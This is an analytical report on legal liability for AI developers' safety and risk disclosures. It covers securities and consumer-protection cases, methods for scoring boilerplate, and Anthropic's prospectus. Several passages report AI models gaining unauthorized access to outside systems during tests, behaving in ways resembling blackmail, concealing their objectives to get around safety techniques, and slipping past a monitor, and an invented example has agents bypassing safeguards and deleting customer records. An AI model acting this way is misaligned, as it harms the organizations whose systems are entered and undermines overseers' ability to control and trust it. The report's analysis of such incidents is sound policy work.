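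Only the text that told customers the most about SolarWinds's practices exposed the company to liability. A lawyer could reasonably advise an AI developer to publish less text of that kind. White & Case links the SEC's withdrawal from the case to a new focus on deliberate fraud in cybersecurity disclosure. That focus makes a similar case over careless safety statements less likely.

DWS, a German asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, promoted itself as a leader in sustainable investment and said that it built environmental and social factors into its investment process. The SEC found that DWS had not adequately carried out parts of its own policy, and the firm's American subsidiary paid $19 million in 2023 without admitting or denying the findings. Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS €25 million in 2025 over similar claims.

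Regulators compared DWS's description of its process with the process it actually followed, so they did not have to measure how sustainable its investments were. They could do the same with a developer that publishes a safety framework. If the framework requires a named committee to approve every release, investigators can look for the approvals without settling whether the model was safe. DWS's former head of sustainability had publicly disputed its claims, and a safety researcher could alert investigators to an ignored framework in the same way.

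Boeing is the clearest example of securities enforcement over a dangerous product. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, an internal review had already identified a flight-control system as a safety problem that needed fixing. A second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million, again without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC can therefore act on a false claim about safety, at least when the product is central to a listed company's value, though in this case it acted years after the crashes.

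### Consumer-protection cases against OpenAI

Consumer-protection law covers statements that securities law may not. It applies to private companies and prohibits claims that would mislead customers, regardless of their effect on a share price. Regulators often don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, the first state to do so according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also cites advertisements that presented ChatGPT as useful for almost anything without mentioning that it can be wrong. Florida alleges that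 the company knew of serious dangers and suppressed internal warnings.

Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The state is also asking the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products.

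Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also blame OpenAI for agents that broke into other companies' systems. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI pointed to parental controls and other age-specific safeguards, and said it would work with states on industry-wide policies.

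These are all allegations. The claim about testing is the most relevant to disclosure rules, but it could be hard to prove because "adequate" has no agreed meaning for a chatbot, so each side can call experts. It would be easier to prove that OpenAI had promised a particular test and skipped it. The Associated Press adds that the allegations may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

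The possible penalties are much larger than in the AI-washing cases. Florida's attorney general has spoken of billions of dollars. Florida law allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so 100,000 violations could bring up to $1 billion in penalties, though a court would have to decide what counts as one violation. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims from nearly every state, according to the Associated Press. That case was about the design of Meta's products as well as its statements, so it is only a rough guide to what a misleading safety claim would cost.

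Developers might also argue that consumer law doesn't apply to technical reports and safety frameworks, because these are contributions to public debate and not advertising. Nike made a similar argument when a Californian activist sued it over statements defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's supreme court ruled in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. Courts would find it easier to treat a safety report as commercial speech if the developer also uses it to win customers than if it sends the report only to a regulator.

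### The FTC's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

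Together, those documents would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. For instance, they could compare a marketing claim about reliable safeguards with an internal log of the safeguards failing. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

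The demands are a way to gather evidence, not a finding or even an accusation that either company broke the law. Curi noted that Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. If enforcement looks like punishment for a political dispute, other developers may learn to avoid offending officials rather than to write more accurately.

The FTC also has limited power to fine a company for a first deception. It often obtains an order forbidding further misstatements, then seeks civil penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the order. A similar order could require an AI developer to keep evidence for every safety claim, which might change the developer's conduct more than a modest fine would.

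### The SEC's priorities in late 2026

David Woodcock became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026. In his first public speech, he stressed fraud and showed some tolerance for honest mistakes, according to Magee and Kernisky (2026) in *SEC's Enforcement Director Delivers First Public Remarks*. In his October 30 interview, he said investors need accurate information so that they "know what they're getting into", Prentice reported. He said "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to provide it. He named no company, filing or deal under examination, EconoTimes noted.

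Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* describes two kinds of fraud that Woodcock's staff are looking for: the use of AI to trick people on social media, and companies' failure to properly disclose their own use of AI. Neither covers a developer that discloses its use of AI fully but exaggerates how carefully it tests its models.

SEC enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). SEC leaders say they don't measure success by case counts, and WilmerHale expects a new analytics office to help investigators find anomalies sooner. The agency paid more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in 2026. Such awards could matter for AI safety, since employees are often the only people who can tell that a claim about testing is untrue.

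Civil penalties across all of the SEC's cases that year totaled $343 million. In the earlier hypothetical example, a single penalty of $780 million, more than twice that total, would have been needed to make safety work cheaper than reassuring text. Penalties of a few hundred thousand dollars are unlikely to change a large developer's decisions.

### Whether comment letters and lawsuits improve the text

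The SEC can also question a company's disclosures without having to prove fraud. Its staff review each listed company's filings at least once every three years and can send a comment letter asking the company to explain or expand what it wrote. The company has to reply, and the SEC later publishes the correspondence. Staff could ask a developer, for example, which tests the sentence "we evaluate our models for dangerous capabilities" refers to and whether any result has ever delayed a release.

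Mayme Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, describes letters from 2025 that asked companies how they had developed and validated their AI, how much they depended on outside suppliers and what the AI actually did in the business. Some also asked about policies for governing its use. These are useful questions, but Donohue doesn't show whether companies answered them better in later filings.

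Older research gives some grounds for optimism. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that companies that had received no letter about their risk factor disclosures changed them more in the following year if the SEC had written to the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. A few pointed letters to the largest AI developers might therefore influence the rest of the industry. However, a bigger change in wording isn't necessarily an improvement, and the study doesn't show whether companies managed the risks any better.

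The threat of lawsuits may have a similar effect. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) compared risk-factor disclosures before and after the 2005 mandate. When the disclosures were voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. The gap narrowed after the mandate because companies less likely to be sued improved. So the safe harbor did encourage better warnings from companies that needed its protection, which is evidence against the view that it produces only padding.

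That evidence comes from the early years of the requirement. Risk sections later grew longer, which suggests that the improvement didn't last or that padding outweighed it.

### The objection that liability makes companies say less

Legal risk can discourage companies from disclosing information as well as from lying. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, found that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005. The lawsuits may not explain the whole change, because companies that get sued are usually in some trouble, which may also lead them to disclose less.

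Studies of changes in the law avoid some of that problem, but their results conflict. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) found that companies disclosed more after state laws made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf, which is consistent with the objection. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) studied court decisions that changed how easily shareholders could bring securities class actions. They found that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when the risk of a lawsuit fell, perhaps because they had less need to prevent lawsuits by warning of bad news early. The type of lawsuit may explain the difference. Both studies rely heavily on voluntary financial forecasts, which are very different from reports of dangerous model behavior.

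The law gives companies a reason to stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders can't sue under the half-truth provision of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even when the SEC's rules required the information. They must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. A developer is therefore much safer from shareholder claims if it never mentions biological risks than if it writes "we test for biological risks" and hides a bad result. The SEC can still penalize a company for leaving out a required item, and liability for omissions is stricter in a prospectus.

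The objection is therefore strongest against a rule that increases penalties for false statements but lets companies choose which subjects to cover. It is much weaker against a rule that lists the facts a company must report, because omitting one is then a violation that an official can see by reading the filing. The official needs the power to penalize omissions, since shareholders mostly can't.

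Legislators can also give candid predictions more protection than statements about the past. A developer's estimate that its next model has a 10% chance of reaching some dangerous capability deserves a safe harbor, because the developer will not publish it otherwise. A report of how many tests it ran last year and what the results were does not need one. A company could avoid liability for a wrong prediction by showing that it had a reasonable basis and recorded it at the time, which would reward companies more for documenting their reasoning than for adding warnings. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes a related approach by penalizing false statements about catastrophic risk but excusing those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

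## Telling specific risk disclosure from boilerplate

A law that lists the facts a company must report still needs somebody to judge whether the company has reported them. One reader can do this for one annual report. A regulator may have thousands to get through, so researchers have developed ways of scoring risk sections by computer. Two invented passages show how the scores work and where they go wrong. An AI developer printed this one last year:

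> Our AI agents may bypass safeguards, which could harm customers and expose us to legal claims.

This year it printed this instead:

> In March 2026 our AI agents bypassed safeguards at Northbank and deleted 3% of its customer records. We paid $4 million to settle legal claims.

### Counting names, dates and amounts

Specific text tends to contain names and figures. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, turned that idea into a score:

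specificity = number of specific items ÷ number of words

Software finds the items, which can be people, places, organizations, percentages, sums of money, times or dates. The developer's first passage has none in its 16 words, so it scores 0. The second has four ("March 2026", "Northbank", "3%" and "$4 million") in 25 words, so it scores 4/25, or 0.16. That is about three times the average of 0.054 in the 14,865 American annual reports from 2006 to 2011 that Hope and colleagues scored.

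As a check on the software, accounting students rated 95 risk sections by hand. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The software can therefore put a large batch of filings in roughly the right order, but it isn't reliable enough to judge a single company's filing.

The items that count toward the score are poorly suited to AI safety. Percentages and sums of money count but plain numbers don't, so "our agents bypassed safeguards 412 times" adds nothing. A list of competitors raises the score, even though their names have no bearing on whether a model is safe. Investors may well want such a list, and Hope and colleagues mention a 2015 lawsuit against the online furniture seller Wayfair for leaving its competitor Overstock out of its risk factors.

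### Comparing this year's text with last year's

Cosine similarity measures how far two texts use the same words. If *a* is the number of times a word appears in the first text and *b* is the number of times it appears in the second, then, adding up over all the words:

cosine similarity = Σ*ab* ÷ (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. No word appears twice in either of the developer's passages, so the top of the fraction is simply the number of words they share. There are eight: "our", "AI", "agents", "safeguards", "and", "to", "legal" and "claims". The bottom is √16 × √25, or 20, so the similarity is 8/20, or 0.40. ("Bypass" and "bypassed" count as different words here, although some software treats them as one.)

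A high similarity score against last year's report suggests that the company mostly reprinted it, and a high score against a rival's report suggests boilerplate. Brown and Tucker (2011) brought this method into accounting research in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, which studied management's discussion of the year's results. They found that companies with larger economic changes rewrote more, as they should, but that companies rewrote less over the decade even as their texts grew longer. A company whose business hasn't changed may have little to add, so reprinting isn't always a fault. But for an AI developer, an unchanged risk section would be a bad sign in any year when it had given its models new capabilities, such as control of a customer's computer.

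Both scores are easy to fool. The table applies them to three further versions of the developer's warning.

| Version | Specificity | Similarity to last year's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's passage | 0/16 = 0 | 1 |
| This year's account of the incident | 4/25 = 0.16 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Last year's passage with "may bypass" changed to "have bypassed" | 0/16 = 0 | 14/16 = 0.88 |
| "Safety controls on the company's autonomous systems might fail, injuring clients and leading to costly lawsuits." | 0/16 = 0 | 2/16 = 0.13 |
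| Last year's passage plus "We compete with Google, Meta and OpenAI." | 3/23 = 0.13 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

Changing "may bypass" to "have bypassed" turns a warning into an admission, the distinction at issue in the Alphabet and Facebook lawsuits, but it barely lowers the similarity score. Rewriting the old warning in synonyms produces a lower similarity score than the developer's real account of its incident. Adding one irrelevant sentence about competitors can bring the specificity score close to that of the real account. Such scores can help a regulator choose which filings to open first, but someone still has to read the filings.

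### Grading by reading

SEC staff sometimes challenge boilerplate in their comment letters. Hope and colleagues cite a case in which SEC accountant Rufus Decker questioned the 2009 annual report of Eagle Materials, a maker of building products. The company had warned that market conditions could reduce the value of its pension assets. Decker called this "too broad and generic" and couldn't see why the risk would be unique to the company.

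A language model can apply much the same test to thousands of reports. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Bart Jaworski and Andrew Sutton told a model to give each passage about AI risk one of three grades:

- **Boilerplate** has its usual meaning. Their example is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business."
- **Moderate** text names an area of risk, or even explains how the harm could arise, but gives no concrete response. "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" is moderate.
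- **Substantive** text explains how the harm could arise and also gives a concrete response, such as a budget, a deadline or a specific control. A company would qualify by writing that it had set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a certain date.

Under these rules "we monitor" doesn't count as a response, and neither does a governance framework that the company leaves undescribed.

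Both of the developer's passages would probably get a moderate grade. The second is far more informative, but paying a settlement does nothing to prevent another bypass. Adding "Since April, agents have needed a person's approval to delete records" would make the passage substantive. It would also lower the specificity score from 0.16 to 0.14 (5/36), because the added sentence has only one date in its 11 words.

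Anyone reading a single report can do without the model and ask four questions about each passage:

- Could a rival print it unchanged?
- Does it explain how the harm happened, or how it could happen?
- What has the company changed as a result?
- What record would show an outsider that this is true?

The last question goes beyond the British grading scheme, and an investigator would probably care about it most.

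### Whether risk sections tell investors anything

Risk sections only partly deserve their reputation for being useless. In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the types of risk they faced. According to Hope and colleagues, the same study found that companies using more risk-related words later had more volatile share prices, even after allowing for past volatility.

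Specific risk sections seem more useful than vague ones. Hope and colleagues measured how far share prices moved, up or down, in the three days around the filing of an annual report. The average move was about 4%. When a company's risk section was one standard deviation more specific, the move was about 0.08 percentage points larger, a real but tiny effect. Dates and sums of money contributed most to it.

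The study tested whether some lasting trait of the companies might explain both the wording and the price moves. It found no relationship between the 2006 specificity scores and price moves from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk sections in annual reports, as one would expect if investors were reacting to the text.

They also studied 627 cases in which Morgan Stanley analysts had published a best-case and a worst-case value for a company's shares. A wide gap between the two should mean that the price is hard to predict. But the gap reliably predicted how far the price later strayed from the analyst's main forecast only when the company's risk section was specific.

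In one study, companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specific risk sections, presumably to avoid helping competitors. Specificity had a detectable effect on share prices only among companies that reported no research spending, although the difference in effect between the two groups was not statistically significant. Frontier AI developers spend enormous sums on research, so if a rule lets them choose how much detail to give, they will probably give less than the average company does.

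Investors can also be slow to notice new text. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested an investment strategy on the complete history of American quarterly and annual reports. The strategy was to buy shares in companies that had left their reports mostly unchanged and bet against companies that had changed theirs. At best, it earned 1.88% a month more than its risk would explain, or over 22% a year. Changes in the text also predicted later profits, news and bankruptcies. Yet share prices did not react when the reports came out, which suggests most investors had missed the changes.

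That last finding doesn't fit easily with the others. Brown and Tucker found larger price reactions to filings in which management's discussion had changed more, although analysts didn't revise their forecasts any more than usual. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors during the year had lower returns around the filing date than companies that didn't. The studies measured different things, and Hope and colleagues ignored the direction of price moves, so rises and falls could not cancel out. All of them still imply that changed wording deserves attention. They also suggest that companies have a motive to leave the wording alone, because new risk text tends to be bad for the share price.

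Nonprofessional investors may also respond to detail. In Arikan's experiment, reported in *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors’ judgments*, people who read a generic warning reacted less strongly than people who read a specific one, at least when they already had some information about the risk.

### How annual reports became longer and more repetitive

Useful sentences in annual reports are getting harder to find. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analyzed 75,991 American annual reports from 1996 to 2013. Median length rose from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000, while specificity fell.

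They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common among all companies that year, and as "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. The volume of each roughly tripled. These definitions are broad, because one such phrase is enough to put an otherwise informative sentence in either category. The median company also repeated more sentences word for word within a single report, totaling 800 words in 1996 and almost 3,300 in 2013.

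Dyer and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts text into subjects by which words tend to occur together. Of the 150 subjects identified, three accounted for virtually all of the growth: the valuation of assets, internal controls and risk factors. Each grew sharply when a new requirement took effect. Companies to which a requirement was barely relevant also wrote more, and their additions were often especially generic.

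Requiring every listed company to discuss AI risk would probably have the same result. A rule limited to companies that develop or heavily depend on AI would produce few enough pages for a regulator to read.

### AI risk in American annual reports

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 American listed companies for AI terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024, about seven times the share for 2022.

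Many of these companies don't seem to regard AI as part of their business. In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned it in the risk section but not in their business description, while only 7% did the reverse. The warning is often about other people's AI. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, for example, expected cyberattacks to accelerate as attackers adopted more sophisticated tools, including AI.

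The researchers checked 385 of their keyword matches by hand, and all but two were about AI. This shows that the search picked up little irrelevant text, but it doesn't measure how much relevant text the search missed. The published keyword list includes "chatbot" and "machine learning" but not "large language model", so the search would miss a sentence like "Our large language models may leak confidential data." The effect on the 43% is probably small, because a company with that concern is likely to use the term "AI" somewhere in its risk section.

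The figure can also be too high, because a company counted if its risk section contained a single AI term, even in a sentence that described no risk. When the researchers read a sample of 495 AI sentences from risk sections, they discarded 51 as headings, vague mentions or other text that wasn't about risk.

That sample came from the 2024 reports of 50 companies: the 10 largest American technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI among their risks for the first time without mentioning it in their description of the business. Two researchers independently labelled the remaining 444 sentences. The table gives the average number of sentences per report on each type of risk.

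| Group | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Random companies | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| First mention, risk section only | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The two researchers agreed on most labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.60 for competitive risks to 0.82 for societal risks.

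"Societal" risks included discrimination, privacy, misinformation, criminal misuse and technical failure. The researchers found no sentence about dangerous AI capabilities, the risks of many AI systems interacting, or AI's effects on jobs and the environment. The sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all train large models. Leaving these subjects out may have been legal, but readers could not have learned anything about catastrophic risk from these reports.

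The largest technology companies also tended to blame outsiders, such as suppliers of faulty data or people who misuse a model, and rarely acknowledged their own part in creating the risk. Meta warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with AI. A few companies were more forthcoming. Cognizant, an IT services company, wrote that it had to spend heavily on testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias, and that this could reduce its profit margins.

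Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read reports from 50 companies and concluded that boilerplate was common in every group. They recommend more specific rules, like those for cybersecurity. But they admit they had no systematic measure of boilerplate, so the study can't show what share of American AI disclosure is generic.

### AI risk in British annual reports

To measure this, Jaworski and Sutton collected 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 British companies published between 2020 and early 2026. A keyword search found 24,189 passages that might concern AI. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, labelled each passage by what it described, such as a risk, the company's own use of AI or a harm that had already occurred. It also graded the passages about risk.

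In 2020, 2.8% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk. The share reached 9.8% in 2023, tripled to 30.4% in 2024 and was 41.2% in 2025. The 2025 share is close to the American figure for 2024, the year covered by many of the British reports published in 2025.

Of the 643 reports in 2025 that mentioned AI risk, the model graded 11% as boilerplate, 78.5% as moderate and 10.4% as substantive (4.3% of all 2025 reports). Most of what British companies write about AI is therefore not boilerplate. In a typical report, the company names a real problem, such as AI-assisted fraud or new regulation, but doesn't describe concretely what it is doing about it. A rule that required a response to each risk would affect most of this text, unlike one that only banned generic statements.

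Some of the rise in AI disclosure has been substantive. The share of reports mentioning AI risk that are substantive has stayed near 10% since 2023, so the number of detailed reports has grown about as fast as the number of vague ones. There were 67 detailed reports in 2025, up from roughly three in 2020.

The 4.3% probably understates how many companies gave at least some detail. The researchers gave each report the most common grade among its passages, so a report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones counted as moderate. A regulator that wanted to know whether companies had properly explained their most serious AI risk would need to grade only the passage about that risk.

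In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% of those from companies on AIM, its market for smaller companies. British companies on both markets have the same statutory duty to describe their principal risks. But Main Market companies are larger and follow stricter listing and governance rules, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. It does show that a general duty may achieve little without other pressure.

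### How far to trust the British figures

To test the model, one person labelled 474 passages from 30 reports by large companies. The model found 97% of the passages about AI risk, and was right about 82% of the passages it labelled as AI risk. Before calculating these figures, the researchers reviewed every disagreement between the model and the person and could change the person's label, so the figures may overstate the model's accuracy. Even so, errors on this scale could not have produced a fifteen-fold rise in the share of reports mentioning AI risk.

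The model was much worse at sorting risks into ten types. Its average agreement with a person was 0.33, which is the number of labels both chose divided by the number either chose. They would score 0.33 if, for example, the person picked "cybersecurity" and the model picked "cybersecurity", "reputation" and "regulation". Some of the model's extra labels were reasonable, but a claim such as "25.7% of reports mention AI cybersecurity risks" needs more caution than the overall trend.

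The 4.3% depends on the three grades, which none of these scores tests. Jaworski and Sutton say the boundary between moderate and substantive is subjective, and with only one human annotator, they couldn't show how often two people would agree. Before using grades like these to decide which companies to investigate, a regulator should have two people grade the same few hundred passages without seeing each other's answers or the model's.

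Almost none of the reports described harm that AI had already caused. The model flagged nine such passages in seven of the 9,821 reports, and the researchers confirmed only five, in four reports, when they read them. The model's count of nine is oddly low, because it wrongly applied the harm label 40 times in the 474 test passages alone. The difference is hard to explain unless the researchers changed their software between the test and the full run. But the scarcity is consistent with the American study of 307 AI incidents, in which companies specifically disclosed very few.

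AI risk disclosures may be vague because annual reports are a poor place for detail, because companies don't yet have AI controls worth describing, or because lawyers advised them to say less. If inexperience were the main cause, the share of substantive disclosures should have risen as companies learned, but so far it hasn't. A new provision of the UK Corporate Governance Code may offer a better test. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that apply the code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked effectively. If descriptions of AI controls become more concrete in those reports, the earlier vagueness was at least partly a choice.

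### Why detailed text doesn't prove safer conduct

A specific statement can be false. Hope and colleagues assumed that companies can withhold details but can't supply misleading ones. The AI-washing cases show that companies can do that too. Workado's disputed accuracy figure, for example, would have raised the company's specificity score.

True details can also mislead, because a company with more accidents has more to write about. The invented developer scores 0.16 only because its agents destroyed a customer's records. A rival might score 0 because it had no such accident or because it never checked for one. Campbell and colleagues found that riskier companies disclose more risk factors, so a ranking of developers by specificity could easily put the most dangerous one first, and investors who treated the ranking as a measure of safety would reward that developer.

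Detail may also make people feel safer than they are. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which more specific text about the *causes* of a risk made investors more willing to invest, because the risk felt more knowable. A developer that explains precisely how its agents get past safeguards could leave readers thinking it has the problem under control, even if it has fixed nothing.

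A disclosure may be graded substantive even if the control it describes exists only on paper. The British grading instructions give the example of a company that requires bias audits of every model in use, with a quarterly review by its risk committee. Any company that printed that sentence could get the top grade, whether or not it had ever carried out an audit. But an official can check the claim by asking to see the last four quarterly reviews. The same instructions class "AI presents both opportunities and risks that we actively manage" as boilerplate, and an official reading that sentence wouldn't know which document to ask for.

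## What AI developers tell investors: the Anthropic prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus with the SEC as part of a Form S-1 registration statement. No other American company whose main business is frontier models had gone public. The law is stricter about a prospectus than about an annual report. People who buy shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement or the omission of a required fact without proving intent to deceive, and the safe harbor for forecasts doesn't apply. If the threat of liability makes AI developers candid with investors, the effect should appear in a prospectus.

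### The length of the risk section

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words over more than 90 pages, about 30% of the filing. They are longer than the entire median American annual report was in 2013. Among the other technology companies' offerings that Mills compared, Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, came second with 50,400 words of risk factors, and Meta had used 15,600.

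The length of a risk section is weak evidence of candor. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Quantinuum's risk section was more than three times as long as Meta's, though nobody expects Quantinuum's computers to endanger humanity.

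### Warnings, admissions and conflicts of interest

In the most quoted passage, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The warning gives no probability and names no model, so another developer could use it almost unchanged. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more precise elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

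Another general warning gives investors more information about who would pay for a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic wrote that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm. The victims would bear any losses that neither the company nor its insurers could pay.

Anthropic's specific admissions are harder for a rival to copy. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case the model obtained administrator access and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic also told investors that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

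Nolan reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) "may decline as a result", which affects how far anyone can trust its future safety reports.

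Anthropic was also fairly open about its conflicts of interest. It said its success depends largely on building the best models and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI companies, describes the core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this, and that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Yet Anthropic presented the offering as a step toward reducing AI's risks, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

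New shareholders will have little say in how the company handles these conflicts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This protects safety spending from impatient investors, but investors alarmed by the risk section can't vote for more caution and can only sell their shares or try to persuade the people in charge.

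### Facts that were already public

Anthropic had already published most of its important admissions before any investor read the prospectus.

| Statement to investors | Type | Earlier publication |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could pose existential risks | General warning | Public statements over several years |
| Models have behaved in ways resembling blackmail | Specific admission | Safety report on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
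| Four models gained access to outside systems | Specific admission | Three incidents in July 2026, the fourth in early September |
| Capabilities may outrun safety measures | Conflict of interest | Similar warning in the September report |
| Anthropic may soon reach its own threshold for AI-accelerated research | Specific admission | Absent from the October prospectus and added on November 2 |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, explains how the company found the first three incidents. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found the three incidents within a day and contacted the affected organizations the following Monday. The two it reached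 had not noticed the intrusions.

Here, one developer's disclosure clearly changed a rival's conduct. OpenAI's report led Anthropic to look for a problem it didn't know it had, and to suspend its cybersecurity tests when it found signs of one. Both companies were still private, so neither was responding to a duty to file annual reports.

The voluntary reports also had problems. Anthropic's first search missed some records, and the company did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and published that number so readers could see how extensive the search was.

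Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. A rule that required only one prompt report would have left the first explanation unrevised.

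Mills reports that Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. Anthropic gave the same reassurance in the September assessment, but also wrote that its testing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that one new type of monitor would have missed the worst incident. An investor who read only the reassurance would have had too favorable a picture.

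Anthropic disclosed the clearest new fact a week after its first filing, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In the amended risk factors, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" that definition, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic may have said so elsewhere first, but adding the statement to the prospectus made the company legally answerable to investors for it.

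Repeating old facts may still have been worthwhile, as it seems to have been for mine safety. Anthropic's prospectus gathered them from several technical reports into one document that its directors had to sign.

### How other developers' filings compare

The annual reports of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2024 covered AI risk much more narrowly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found nothing about dangerous capabilities in the sample they read. Later reports may cover more, since the sample predates the incidents of 2026.

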